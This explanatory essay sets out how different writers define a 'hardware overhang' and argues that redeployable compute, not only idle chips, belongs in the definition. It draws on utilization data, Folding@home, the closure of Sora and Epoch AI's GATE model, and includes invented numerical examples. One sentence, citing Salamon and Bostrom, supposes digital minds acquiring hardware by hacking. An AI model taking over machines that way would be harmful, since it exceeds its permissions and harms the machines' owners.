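# Idle and cheaply redeployable compute in the definition of a hardware overhang

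## What "hardware overhang" means and where the definitions differ

A hardware overhang is a stock of existing computing hardware that a new method in artificial intelligence (AI) could quickly use. Some writers call it a "compute overhang" or "computing overhang". AI forecasters use the idea to explain how AI could improve abruptly even though chip factories work at a steady pace. A new method can arrive in a day and run on chips that the world has accumulated over many years.

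In AI, "compute" means both the computing hardware available for AI work and the amount of calculation that hardware performs. Developers use it for training and inference. In training, they build a model by passing a very large body of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its output improves. This typically takes thousands of connected chips running for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model each time someone asks it a question or gives it a task. It continues for as long as people use the model, and running twice as many copies takes roughly twice as many chips.

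The basic worry is that ample hardware will already exist when someone works out how to build human-level AI. Anders Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post about a talk that he and Carl Shulman had given the day before, gives the simplest form of the argument, which depends on whether hardware or software comes last. If hardware comes last, the first human-level system will run on about the largest machine its builders can afford, leaving little computing power for more copies. Further growth then has to wait for better and more plentiful hardware. If software comes last, hardware will already have improved past the point needed to support a human-level mind, and the first working program will need only a small part of what exists. Its owners can then run many copies at once, or a faster or bigger version. Sandberg called this a "hardware overhang" and concluded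 that anyone pessimistic about software should expect human-level AI to come late and its consequences to come very suddenly.

As evidence that software was the bottleneck, he cited a billionfold growth in hardware capacity since 1970 without an equally large gain in machine intelligence. The paper behind the talk, Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), started from a then-popular forecast that cheap processing power would, more or less by itself, bring human-level AI before 2060.

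Eliezer Yudkowsky had written something similar in *Hard takeoff* (2008). He argued that getting AI right could give the world a sudden jolt, because the world was full of "incredibly fast computers we don't know how to use for thinking". Those computers were presumably already running spreadsheets, web servers and other software, so even this early version includes hardware that is in use, as long as it isn't being used for AI.

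### Many copies of a finished system

The usual citation for the term is Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's 2012 book chapter *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, which uses the phrase "computing overhang". An editor copied this reference into the AI Alignment Forum's *Computing Overhang* entry in September 2020. Two shorter texts, each sharing an author with the chapter, show what the phrase covered.

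Salamon and Bostrom (2011), in *The Intelligence Explosion*, described a population of digital minds growing to fill the available hardware, either by purchase or by other means such as hacking. Purchases would continue until a new AI earned less than the cost of the computation it needed. This growth does not require idle machines, because a buyer who can pay more than the present users can outbid them, and a hacker can take over a machine that is already in use.

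The other text, Muehlhauser and Bostrom's *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), has the more compact definition. If computing power keeps doubling while the algorithms for general intelligence prove very hard to find, then by the time somebody finds them there could be "tremendous amounts of cheap computing power" on which to run human-level AIs, and copying could quickly make these AIs more numerous than people. Hardware can be cheap because each chip does so much calculation per dollar, even if every chip is in use, or because nobody wants it. Muehlhauser and Bostrom did not specify which they meant.

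Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, also from 2014, discusses the overhang in a chapter on how long a human-level system would take to become vastly more capable than people. The chapter models the rate at which intelligence grows as the effort going into improving the system divided by how strongly the system resists improvement ("recalcitrance"). Bostrom thought hardware would offer little resistance once the software worked. Doubling the budget buys twice as many computers, which can run twice as many copies, and a project can use cloud services instead of waiting for machines to be delivered. The room for growth depends on how much hardware the system needs at the start. A program that runs on a personal computer could be scaled up by a factor of thousands for a million dollars, whereas one that already fills a supercomputer is expensive to enlarge at all.

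Bostrom's "hardware overhang" means that when the software arrives, enough computing power already exists to run vast numbers of copies at great speed. That hardware may already be in use. Bostrom expected that in a competitive market, investors would bid up the price of *existing* computing infrastructure until running one more copy cost about what the copy earned. They would need to bid up the price only if others also wanted the machines.

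Within months, a participant in *Superintelligence 6*, one session of an online reading group on the book, objected to this. If hardware is cheap and useful, they asked, why would the project not have been using a lot of it well before its AI reached human level? Another participant suggested two possible answers. A system below some threshold might be unable to use extra hardware, though that leaves the threshold unexplained. Or a human-level system might gain access to new resources because it can earn or steal money, though this seemed to fit a handful of people in a basement better than a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

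The objection is a good one against idle hardware, but it has much less force against hardware that somebody else is using. A weak AI may not be worth enough to justify outbidding a bank or a film studio for servers, while a strong one may be. In that case, the project would have had a sound reason to leave those machines alone until its software worked.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, includes hardware already in use in its definition. *Hardware overhang* (2018) uses the term for a situation where large quantities of hardware "can be diverted to running powerful AI systems" as soon as the software exists. "Diverted" implies that the hardware is already being used for something else. The fuller explanation likewise says that if owners *repurpose* the hardware, there will probably be many powerful AI systems as soon as there is one. In the contrasting case, the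 software arrives before the hardware to run it has become cheap, so the first powerful AI is very expensive and stays rare.

The word "diverted" implies that hardware must be available for AI systems to use, as well as exist. A laptop in somebody's bag exists, but nobody planning a fleet of AI systems can count on it. AI Impacts did not state how fast or how cheap the diversion has to be, and whether hardware counts toward an overhang depends mostly on that speed and cost.

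### A much larger training run

In the definitions so far, the jump comes from running very many copies of a finished system. A second meaning came into use alongside this one in 2020, prompted by OpenAI's language model GPT-3. In *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020), Andy Jones used an estimate that GPT-3 had cost about $5 million in compute to train. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were together spending roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital investment. Jones argued that companies with such budgets could immediately afford a project a hundred times the size of GPT-3, and that GPT-3 had just given them a reason to start one. He used "overhang" to mean an ability to build transformative AI that had existed for some time without anybody realizing it.

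Hardly any of this depends on idle chips. Jones put the hardware behind GPT-3 at about 1% of what Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sold to data centers in a single quarter. A run a hundred times larger would take roughly a quarter's sales, and he noted that several companies attempting it together could exhaust the supply, which manufacturers could hardly increase within months. Most of the chips for the larger run were not in storage. Nvidia would make them anyway, and AI companies would have to get them ahead of other customers. The companies had the money but were not yet convinced they should spend it. One could fairly say that this is not a hardware overhang, since part of the hardware did not exist yet.

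Jones's sense of the word has nevertheless caught on. Zach Stein-Perlman, in *Taboo “compute overhang”* (2023), reported that researchers were using several definitions and that his friends gave different answers when he asked them. The most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. He thought this concept was useless. As the comments under the post explain, very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good methods, so the definition means almost nothing unless someone specifies the methods. He preferred that people drop the term or define it each time they use it. If it had to have one official meaning, he proposed that an overhang exists to the extent that "the largest training runs could quickly be scaled up".

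This definition makes the overhang a matter of degree and takes speed into account. It does not require the hardware to be idle, since a laboratory can enlarge its biggest run with chips from a storeroom, chips it has been using to serve customers, or rented chips. The comments add that what matters for forecasting is how much hardware a laboratory is using and how much it could use if it wanted to, not the global supply. That remark fits training better than copying, because a single laboratory decides how big its run will be, while the number of copies in the world depends on everybody who can get the software and a machine.

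In the same discussion, Lukas Gloor objected that the proposal had drifted from Bostrom's subject. Bostrom was asking what happens *after* somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Later writers had begun to ask about sudden progress on the way to AGI. Gloor suggested keeping two terms.

A pre-AGI overhang exists to the degree that people could find an algorithm sufficient for AGI before they have scaled training runs to the largest size attainable on short notice. That could be true because current algorithms, with obvious adjustments, need only more scale, or because a discoverable insight would bring AGI within reach of such scale. Gloor used the Manhattan Project as his yardstick for what developers could attain. An effort that large would clearly take over hardware already in use, so the attainable compute includes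 busy chips as well as idle ones.

A post-AGI overhang is the difference between how much intelligence the first AGI gets out of its training compute and how much a better design could get out of the same amount. Gloor first described it as a gap in compute, then corrected himself. The hardware is busy both before and after the improvement, and no chips have to change hands, so idleness is not relevant. "Hardware overhang" is a doubtful name for this, because the slack is in the software.

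LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, has a wiki entry called *Computing Overhang* that defines the term similarly. It describes a situation in which new algorithms can exploit existing computing power far more efficiently than before. For AGI, this means that such systems could run on a small fraction of "the easily available hardware resources" and then multiply across countless computers. The entry doesn't specify to whom the hardware is easily available, or at whose expense.

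Its one numerical example comes from a report by the US president's science advisers. Between 1988 and 2003, solving a benchmark production-planning problem became about 43 million times faster, with a factor of roughly 1,000 coming from better hardware and 43,000 from better algorithms. This is impressive evidence that algorithms matter, but it is a weak example of an overhang. A factor of 43,000 over fifteen years averages about a doubling every year, and the figures alone don't show a sudden jump.

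### "Diverted" hardware and a "backlog"

Few of these definitions require idle chips. The association with idle chips comes partly from the word "overhang", which suggests something piled up and about to fall, and partly from descriptions like the one in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its entry *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?* discusses the claim that fast AI development is safer because it keeps an overhang from forming. The entry describes the feared moment as a sudden leap in abilities when people finally turn a "large backlog of computing hardware" over to AI. Unlike AI Impacts' "diverted", "backlog" suggests machines that sit unused until the right program is available.

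Yudkowsky and Soares do not consistently treat an overhang as idle hardware. As they describe the argument, no overhang forms as long as humanity uses a sizable fraction of its computing power to run the smartest AIs. A world whose chips all ran around the clock on video and advertising would not meet this condition. They also consider the case where building an AI takes much more compute than running one. Once training ends, they point out, the hardware that was busy with training is free to run large numbers of fast-thinking AIs.

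That case also connects the two jumps, which are easy to confuse because both can use the same machines, though in different amounts. As an invented example, suppose owners could turn a million chips over to a new use, one copy of a finished system needs ten chips, and the largest training run so far used 50,000. For running copies, the overhang is 100,000 systems, and the chips can be scattered over many sites. For training, the chips allow a run at most twenty times larger, and only if all million can work as one machine. Jones notes that connecting 500,000 chips is a very different problem from connecting 500. If only 200,000 of the million are on a fast enough network, the factor drops from twenty to four. When the 50,000-chip run ends, its own cluster can immediately run 5,000 copies of the result, without using any of the other chips.

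The word "overhang" alone doesn't specify whether the hardware would run a finished system or train a bigger one, or what the hardware is doing now. Its current use matters a good deal when measuring an overhang. If only idle compute counts, meaning chips that no one is using, a world whose data centers run at full load has no overhang. That same world could have an enormous overhang if redeployable compute counts, meaning chips that can move to a new use quickly and for less than the new use is worth.

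## Idle compute

People call chips idle in several situations, including one where the chips are in heavy use. Even chips that are doing no work differ in who can use them and how soon.

Suppose a cloud company has bought 1,000 AI chips. It keeps 200 of them in crates because the building meant for them has no electricity yet. Another 100 are in racks and switched on, but no customer has rented them. A startup has reserved 100 more for the month but isn't running anything on them this week. The other 600 are training a model around the clock, at about a fifth of the speed listed on the manufacturer's specification sheet.

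This company has 400 idle chips. Nobody can use the ones in crates until the building has power. A new customer could have the unrented chips within hours, so they come closest to the popular idea of an overhang. The startup can use its reserved chips at once, but nobody else can unless it gives them up. The 600 training chips are in use but run below full speed. Counting that shortfall as spare capacity would add the equivalent of another 480 chips, more than all the idle chips.

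### Why busy chips run below their peak speed

Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the fraction of the chips' theoretical peak speed that a model uses. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication. To calculate MFU, engineers multiply the number of tokens (fragments of text) the model processes each second by the number of operations each token requires, then divide by the number of operations the chips could perform each second at peak speed.

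Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is the share of a chip's peak computing speed that goes to useful operations. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives MFU for a large language model that the company trained on 6,144 of Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind of chip that does most AI work. Each GPU has a peak of 2,250 trillion operations per second. MFU was 21%, or about 470 trillion useful operations per second, when training ran steadily, and averaged 18% with the slow periods after restarts included. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar average of about 20% for training on a group of Nvidia's own large clusters over two weeks, against a healthy range of 35–50%. MFU data were available for only about a fifth of the work on those clusters.

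Much of the lost speed comes from chips waiting for data or for each other. A chip can often multiply numbers faster than its memory can supply them. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) explains that the chip can then look fully busy while its MFU drops. Chips that train a model together also have to exchange results constantly. If engineers split the model into stages, the chips for the later stages sit idle until the earlier ones finish their first pieces of work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts this loss at roughly 15–25% for a four-stage split. Chips also lower their clock speed to limit heat and power use. Some of the gap is real work, because chips may calculate the same thing twice to save memory, and MFU counts it only once.

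An owner can't use this lost compute for another job, because the gaps mostly last a fraction of a second and the first job's data usually fills the chip's memory. A second large job would also need the same memory and network connections that are already slowing the first.

Better software can recover some of the speed. Reflection AI replaced one routine that had been crowding out communication between chips, and each training step then took 10% less time. The gain went to the job whose software improved, so it came from fixing inefficient software rather than from finding unused hardware. A job running at 21% of peak can become at most about five times faster this way.

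MFU leaves out the time when a run has stopped. Reflection AI's main training run lasted 21.9 days, of which 77% went into steps that contributed to the finished model. The run had to recover from interruptions 103 times, typically taking about ten minutes to reach its next training step. Chips stand idle during such interruptions, but the interruptions are too short and unpredictable to plan another project around. The other 23% also includes 1.7 days when the company was using the cluster for something else.

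### The case for counting only idle chips

Using an idle chip has no opportunity cost, because it displaces no other work. Someone could therefore run even a modestly useful new method on it without outbidding anyone. Estimating an overhang from idle chips requires much less guessing about how valuable the new method will be than estimating it from busy chips.

Idle compute also seems simple to measure by subtracting the chips in use from the total stock. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the growth of AI, estimates how many chips manufacturers have sold and converts them into equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million, and its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put it at roughly 20 million by the end of 2025.

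The number of idle chips is hard to estimate because Epoch AI has no direct count of working chips and instead assumes a delay between sale and operation. If the delay is three months, about 16 million of the 20 million were running at the end of 2025, leaving about 4 million idle. If it is six months, about 12 million were running and 8 million were idle. These idle totals include only chips that nobody has installed yet. To count the unrented and reserved ones, a researcher would need records from their owners and customers.

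### Folding@home in 2020

Folding@home, which has simulated the movements of proteins since 2000, is the best evidence that people can gather idle machines quickly. Volunteers install a program that lets the project use their computers' spare capacity. About 30,000 devices were taking part at the start of 2020. On March 15 the project asked for help against the new coronavirus, and Merritt reported in *Virus War Goes Viral* that within ten days it had arguably become the world's most powerful supercomputer. Folding@home's *2020 in review, and happy new year 2021!* reports that more than 400,000 new devices joined in the first two weeks. The total passed a million in less than three months.

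Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues (2021), in *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets*, estimated Folding@home's peak at 1.01 exaFLOPS, or about a billion billion operations per second. The network had around 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million CPU cores, and its peak was five times that of the fastest conventional supercomputer. Headlines at the time gave larger numbers, such as the 2.4 exaFLOPS in HotHardware's *Folding@home Tops World's Fastest Supercomputer With 2.4 ExaFLOPS For COVID-19 Research*. Shilov (2020), in *Folding@Home Reaches Exascale*, explained that the project's public figures included every device that had returned work in the past 50 days. Zimmerman and colleagues counted only devices that took part in a three-day window and made cautious assumptions about their speed, so their figure better measures how much hardware was available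 at one time.

A big stock of idle hardware moved to a new use within weeks, but the task suited it unusually well. Folding@home divides its simulations into "work units" that don't depend on one another. A volunteer's computer fetches a unit from the project's servers and contacts them again when it has finished, tens of minutes to a few days later. If somebody switches off a laptop before then, the other million machines keep working.

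Training a large AI model is different because the machines have to keep combining their results. Epoch AI calculated in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that training a model with 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) would take about 5,000 years over home connections with the simplest method. Newer methods compress the data and let each machine work longer between exchanges, and Epoch AI concluded that far larger runs over the internet are technically feasible. At the time, though, the largest internet run had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest conventional runs.

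Epoch AI was more doubtful that such projects could assemble enough hardware. Using the 2.4 exaFLOPS figure, it estimated that a network the size of Folding@home could supply about as much computation in 100 days as it took to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. With Zimmerman and colleagues' figure, the same work would take most of a year. Both would be too slow to count as sudden if the redirection window, the time within which compute has to move, were a few weeks.

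Running many copies of a finished AI system resembles simulating proteins more than training does, since each copy can work alone if it fits on one machine. Folding@home is therefore better evidence for a sudden increase in the number of AI systems than in the size of training runs. The systems would still have to be small. Reflection AI's model has 501 billion parameters, which would fill about 250 gigabytes at four bits each, many times what a home graphics card can hold.

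The volunteers also donated their computing time during a pandemic, and few AI companies could expect the same generosity. The project could not keep up with the response. According to a report carried by IPS News, its director, Greg Bowman, said that it ran out of simulations to hand out and that incoming data overloaded its servers.

### Chips without electricity

Data centers can have the opposite problem, with hardware that is ideal for AI but no way to switch it on. In BG2's podcast *All things AI w @altcap @sama & @satyanadella*, released on October 31, 2025, the host asked whether the world might soon have too much compute. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied that power was a bigger issue, along with finishing buildings quickly enough near a source of it. He said a company could end up with "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", and that this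 was already his problem. He lacked "warm shells", meaning buildings with power and cooling ready for the machines. He didn't say how many chips were waiting, so his remark is evidence that Microsoft had idle chips, but not that it had many.

These chips fully meet the definition of idle compute, since no one would lose anything if they were used for a new method. But the method would have to wait until they were installed. That can be quick once a building is ready. Epoch AI notes that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and of weeks by the end of the year. The wait is much longer if the building isn't ready. Tech Newsday's *AI data centre boom hits supply and power limits in the US* (2026) gives 12 to 18 months as a typical construction time, and SemiAnalysis, which tracks data centers, reports that the lack of a gas pipeline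 has helped delay one site until 2029.

Owners can't always get around this by moving the chips elsewhere. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Nadella said that a coming generation of chips will need very different power density and cooling, so he didn't want to build every data center to one specification. Offering more money doesn't help much either, because a buyer who can outbid another customer for a chip still can't get a new grid connection within a week.

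If all the uninstalled chips in Epoch AI's estimate had started up on the same day, the world's working capacity would have grown moderately, from 16 million to 20 million H100 equivalents, or by a quarter. Assuming a longer delay, it would have grown from 12 million to 20 million, or by two-thirds. A single company that got all the chips would have gained far more proportionally, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had only about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the time. But the chips had many owners and came into service gradually, as their buildings and equipment were ready.

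### Why owners rarely leave working chips idle

Once a chip has power, its owner has a strong reason to find work for it. The purchase price is a sunk cost, so the decision to run the chip depends only on whether the rent exceeds the cost of running it.

Electricity gives a rough idea of that cost. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, including cooling and other equipment. That is 1.5 kilowatts for each of 20 million H100 equivalents, or 15 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Suppose staff and repairs bring the total to 30 cents, and the chip cost $30,000 and will last four years. The owner then needs about $1.16 an hour to break even. If the best offer is 50 cents, buying the chip was a mistake, but renting it out still earns 20 cents an hour more than switching it off. Leaving the chip idle makes sense only when the rent falls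 below 30 cents.

A chip may still sit unused for a few days between customers, or while its owner holds out for a better offer. A cloud company may turn down a low bid because its other customers would ask for the same price. Some owners also keep chips in reserve for busy periods or breakdowns, but those chips can do less urgent work until they are needed. Reflection AI used 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack for its main job and ran lower-priority work on the other eight, which it kept as spares.

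Owners of AI chips have had little trouble finding customers in 2026. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports enough demand to use every available chip, including four-year-old H100s, whose rents were rising. Elon Musk's company xAI agreed to rent an entire spare data center, Colossus 1, to Anthropic, a competing AI developer.

If an overhang had to consist of idle chips that a new method could use quickly, there would be almost no overhang today. Most idle AI chips are not yet installed or lack electricity, and most chips with electricity are busy. Doubling the number of chips wouldn't change this as long as their owners could find power and paying customers for them.

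## Compute in use that can be redirected cheaply

Nearly every AI chip that has power is in use, but many are doing work their owners would drop for something better. Those chips count as redeployable compute, alongside idle ones, if they can be switched quickly enough and the switch costs no more than the new use is worth.

How many chips count as cheaply redirectable depends on who wants to move them, how long the move may take, what it costs, and which method the chips would run. A company can reassign its own chips in an afternoon but may wait months for somebody else's. A very valuable method justifies interrupting far more existing work than a slightly better way of tagging photographs does.

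The cost has two parts. Opportunity cost is the value of the work that the chip stops doing. Switching cost is everything else the owner has to pay for the move, such as reprogramming or a contract penalty. Let *o* and *s* be these two costs and *v* the value of the new method, all in dollars per chip-hour (one chip working for one hour). Let *t* be the time the move takes and *W* the redirection window. A chip is redeployable if

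*o* + *s* ≤ *v* and *t* ≤ *W*.

Owners pay most switching costs only once, so *s* depends on how long the chip will run the new method. A $360 switch adds $0.50 an hour if the chip runs the new method for 30 days, and about $2.14 an hour if it does so for a week.

### An invented example

Suppose the world has 10 million identical AI chips. One million are idle and ready to use. The rest do work of varying value, the most valuable being frontier training, which produces the most advanced models. Switching any chip to a new use costs $0.50 an hour.

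| Current use | Chips | Opportunity cost per chip-hour | Opportunity plus switching cost | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (idle) | 1 million | $0 | $0.50 | 1 million |
| Low-value work | 2 million | $1 | $1.50 | 3 million |
| Inference | 4 million | $3 | $3.50 | 7 million |
| Experiments | 2 million | $5 | $5.50 | 9 million |
| Frontier training | 1 million | $10 | $10.50 | 10 million |

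Researchers then use 10,000 chips to show that a new method works, and it turns out to be worth $4 per chip-hour. The jump factor is the compute used for the method after redirection divided by the compute used when it was first shown to work. The totals leave out the 10,000 test chips because they are so few. Someone who counts only idle chips will expect the method to spread to one million chips, a jump factor of 100. But the method is also worth more than the low-value work and the inference, even after the cost of switching, so 7 million chips are redeployable and the jump factor is 700. The second estimate is seven times the first, or about 0.85 orders of magnitude higher.

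The example assumes that the method is worth as much on the seven-millionth chip as on the first, and that a surge in demand for chips doesn't raise their price. If the method's value fell to $3 per chip-hour once 3 million chips were running it, the inference chips would keep running inference and the jump factor would be 300.

Time can have the same effect. If the owners of the inference chips must give their customers three months' notice, an estimate with a one-month window excludes those chips, and the jump factor is again 300. It is also 300 if the new job lasts only a week and the switch costs $360 per chip, because each redeployed inference chip then costs $5.14 an hour.

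Idle compute isn't always redeployable. If 400,000 of the idle chips have no electricity and won't get any for a year, nobody can redeploy them within a month. The redeployable total then falls to 6.6 million chips, of which 600,000 are idle and 6 million are busy. Even an idle chip with power doesn't count as redeployable if the new method is worth less than the cost of switching to it.

### What it costs to move a chip

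The invented 50 cents stands for several expenses, and these vary a good deal between owners.

Before a chip can do new work, engineers have to save the old job's results, load the new software and check that it runs. This is easiest when both jobs use the same kind of chip and software that the company already knows. A cluster that answers questions with one language model can often switch to another model fairly quickly. Switching it to training takes more effort, because training needs other programs to combine results across chips and recover from crashes. Code tuned for Nvidia's chips may need substantial rewriting before it runs well on another manufacturer's.

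Networking matters most for training, since copies of a finished model can run in separate buildings. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI could change the economy, lists high-speed links between chips among the extra costs of large training runs. A data center without those links would have to install them, and the work might finish long after the redirection window has closed. So its chips could be redeployable for running copies of a new system but not for training one.

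The chips may suit the new method badly because they have too little memory or are slow at the kind of arithmetic it uses. A poor fit mostly lowers the value of moving them. If the method ran at half speed on the example's inference chips, it would be worth only $2 per chip-hour there, so the chips would stay on inference, which is worth $3.

Contracts can block a move or make it expensive. A cloud company that has promised chips to a customer can't take them back without breaking its agreement. A penalty of $720 per chip, spread over a month of use, would raise the cost of moving an inference chip in the example from $3.50 to $4.50 an hour, which is more than the method is worth. The customer would pay no penalty for changing what it runs on the chips it rents, so the same chip can be redeployable for the customer but not for the cloud company.

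Closing a service also harms its users. The revenue they would have generated is part of the opportunity cost, while refunds, help with moving their data and the loss of their trust are switching costs. Some users are also entitled to a warning. In *Deprecations*, its page on retiring models that software developers use, OpenAI promises minimum notice periods so that customers can plan, except when there are safety or compliance concerns.

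### OpenAI's closure of Sora

OpenAI launched an app for Sora, its video generator, in September 2025 and announced on March 24, 2026 that it would shut the app down. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), Sora was using a significant amount of compute when all the leading AI companies were short of it.

The *Wall Street Journal* gave the most specific explanation for Sora's shutdown. According to Futurism's account of its report, OpenAI wanted to free computing resources for coding and enterprise products based on its next model, code-named Spud. *Why OpenAI killed Sora*, from the journalist's newsletter Sources, described the same trade-off, since chips making Sora clips were unavailable for OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, and its enterprise products. OpenAI itself was vaguer, saying in CNN's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video app just months after launch*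 (2026) that it had to make trade-offs on products with high compute costs.

Compute may not have been the only reason OpenAI shut down Sora. The Indian Express' *Why OpenAI is shutting down its viral AI video app Sora* noted that OpenAI had given no clear explanation, and Sora had also drawn complaints about copyright and faked videos of real people. Still, the reports agree that Sora used a lot of compute and that OpenAI had other uses for that compute.

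The opportunity cost seems to have been low. Sora was losing roughly $1 million a day, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, a DeepLearning.AI article, and its daily users had fallen to less than half of a peak of about a million. The Indian Express, citing the analytics firm Appfigures, reported that downloads dropped from about 3.3 million as of November 2025 to 1.1 million by February 2026. If chips were Sora's main expense and the reported loss includes them, Sora was earning less per chip-hour than OpenAI paid for the chips, and even a modestly profitable coding product would have been a better use of them.

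OpenAI gave up some possible future income by shutting down Sora. Disney had planned to invest $1 billion in the company and license more than 200 characters for use in Sora. Jacobs (2026), in *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, ending $1 billion Disney deal*, reported that the deal had never closed and no money had changed hands. She also cited a person familiar with the discussions who said that Sora's growing demands had left other research teams with less capacity. This suggests that OpenAI had also been giving up more and more research capacity to keep Sora running.

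The move took anywhere from no time to six months, depending on the part of Sora. OpenAI reportedly diverted Sora's processing to the new model before it announced the closure, but it can't have moved everything by then, because people were still using the service. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* says that the app closed on April 26, 33 days after the announcement, and that the API, the interface through which other companies' software used Sora, would close on September 24. The API did close that day, and *Video generation with Sora* tells developers that it has no one-to-one replacement. With a window of two months, the chips behind the app would count as redeployable, but any that OpenAI still needed for the API would not.

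A count of idle chips would not have included these chips, since they were busy before the move and presumably busy afterwards. The closure is weak evidence about the size of a sudden jump, because the public accounts don't give the number of chips OpenAI freed, and the chips went to improved versions of existing kinds of product. But it does show that a company can cut off a well-known service within weeks when it has a better use for the hardware.

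Moving chips away from Sora didn't destroy the software. On October 12, 2026, PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Video Model Sora Could Get a Second Act* relayed a report that OpenAI was discussing access to Sora with a startup whose founders include Bill Peebles, Sora's former research lead. An owner who can store a model and bring it back later risks less by reassigning its chips, although the users may have left by then.

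### Whose chips count

OpenAI could make these decisions because it controlled the hardware. In the invented example, counting the chips a laboratory could use, as the discussion under Stein-Perlman's post recommends, gives a very different result from counting the world's whole supply.

Suppose one laboratory controls 600,000 of the 10 million chips and uses 300,000 for inference, 200,000 for experiments and 100,000 for frontier training. If it discovers the new method and keeps it secret, it can profitably move its 300,000 inference chips. Its jump factor is then 30, far below the 700 for the world. Counting only its own idle chips would give it no room to expand the method, because it has none. If it can also rent 200,000 of the world's idle chips within the window, the factor rises to 50.

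The worldwide figure matters if other people can use the method too. Once researchers publish an algorithm, or a company releases a model that anyone can download, each chip owner can decide whether to switch. An inventor who keeps the method secret can still rent other owners' chips, but only as fast as it can find the money and sign the contracts. The laboratory can therefore count on its own 300,000 redeployable chips, with the world's 7 million as an upper limit.

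A comment under *Taboo “compute overhang”* lists several uses of the term, including how far AI is from being the most valuable use of an additional unit of compute, and what would happen if it became the most valuable. This is close to a comparison of opportunity costs. In 2008, when Yudkowsky wrote about computers full of spreadsheets and web servers, AI was competing with other software for the machines. Today, most of the specialized chips already run AI, so a new AI method would mainly have to outperform other AI work. Sora, for example, lost its chips to another AI product.

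### Free movement in the GATE model

GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) simulates the division of compute between training and inference over several decades, which requires an assumption about how compute moves between them. More training lets AI perform a wider range of tasks, while more inference lets more "digital workers" perform the tasks it can already do.

An imaginary planner makes all the decisions, aiming to give people as much benefit from consumption as possible over time. The planner works with *effective* compute, which is hardware capacity adjusted for better algorithms. If an improved algorithm needs half as many operations for the same result, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute. In each period, the planner faces the limit

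*D* + *I* ≤ *C*,

where *D* is the effective compute for training, *I* is the total for inference on all tasks and *C* is the whole supply.

This limit doesn't depend on how compute was divided in the previous period, so the planner in GATE could devote 80% of compute to training one year and 20% the next without penalty. The only tradeoff is that compute used for training can't run digital workers. The inequality would allow idle compute, but the procedure that solves the model rules it out by requiring the training and inference shares to add up to 100%.

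Epoch AI's model always lets compute move freely between tasks, but it includes obstacles elsewhere. Adding to the stock of compute becomes disproportionately expensive the faster the planner does it, which represents the difficulty of building chip factories and expanding supply chains. For human workers, the user can choose whether people whose jobs AI takes over move freely to other tasks or never move at all, and Epoch AI acknowledges that both extremes are unrealistic.

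This is a reasonable simplification for GATE's purposes. Each period lasts a year by default, and a $360 switching cost spread over a year is only about four cents an hour. A year is also long enough for many contracts and notice periods to run out. But the simplification makes GATE a poor guide to sudden jumps, because the model treats a move that takes a week the same as one that takes eleven months. GATE also treats all compute as one pool, so a chip on a slow network counts as much for training as any other.

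The invented example's wide range of values would not arise in GATE, because its planner would move chips from $1 work to training, where an extra chip could earn $10, until no such gain remained. In the real world, such gaps can last because chips have many owners, some of whom lack the skills or data for the more valuable work. Epoch AI lists the lack of markets and competing AI companies among GATE's limitations. A gap may also not be real, because chips in frontier training can be worth $10 on average even when one more chip would add much less.

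Two other features of the GATE model bear on an overhang. Software improvements raise the effective compute of every existing chip, while hardware improvements affect only new chips. In GATE, however, software improves gradually as research spending accumulates. The model also lets inference partly substitute for training. With one of its plausible settings, a hundredfold increase in inference compute on a task is as good as a tenfold larger training run. Redirected chips could then make AI more capable without new training, though Epoch AI notes that most individual techniques can shift compute between training and inference by only one or two orders of magnitude.

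### Is "cheap" too vague?

The formula compares the cost of a move with the value of the new method, so even an expensive move counts as cheap enough if the method is worth more. This removes some of the freedom to make the redeployable total larger or smaller by choosing what to call cheap, though one could still object that the number of idle chips is more definite.

The total still depends on the method's value, but one can report a total for each value, as the table's running totals do. At $1 per chip-hour, a new method could draw on 1 million chips. At $2 it could draw on 3 million, at $4 on 7 million, at $6 on 9 million, and at $11 on all 10 million. The corresponding jump factors are 100, 300, 700, 900 and 1,000. Economists would call these chip totals at each price a supply curve. A shorter window gives a lower curve, because fewer chips can move in time.

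The first step on this curve is the idle chips that are ready to use. They are the only chips that would be used for a method worth little more than the cost of switching. A forecaster who counts only idle chips in effect assumes that the new method isn't worth interrupting any existing work for, which is an odd assumption to make about a breakthrough.

The curve also shows when a rough estimate of the method's value is good enough. In the example, the same chips would be redirected whether the method is worth $4 or $5, but the difference between $3.40 and $3.60 matters a great deal because the four million inference chips would be redirected only at the higher figure. A real curve would probably be smoother, since some inference is worth far more than the rest.

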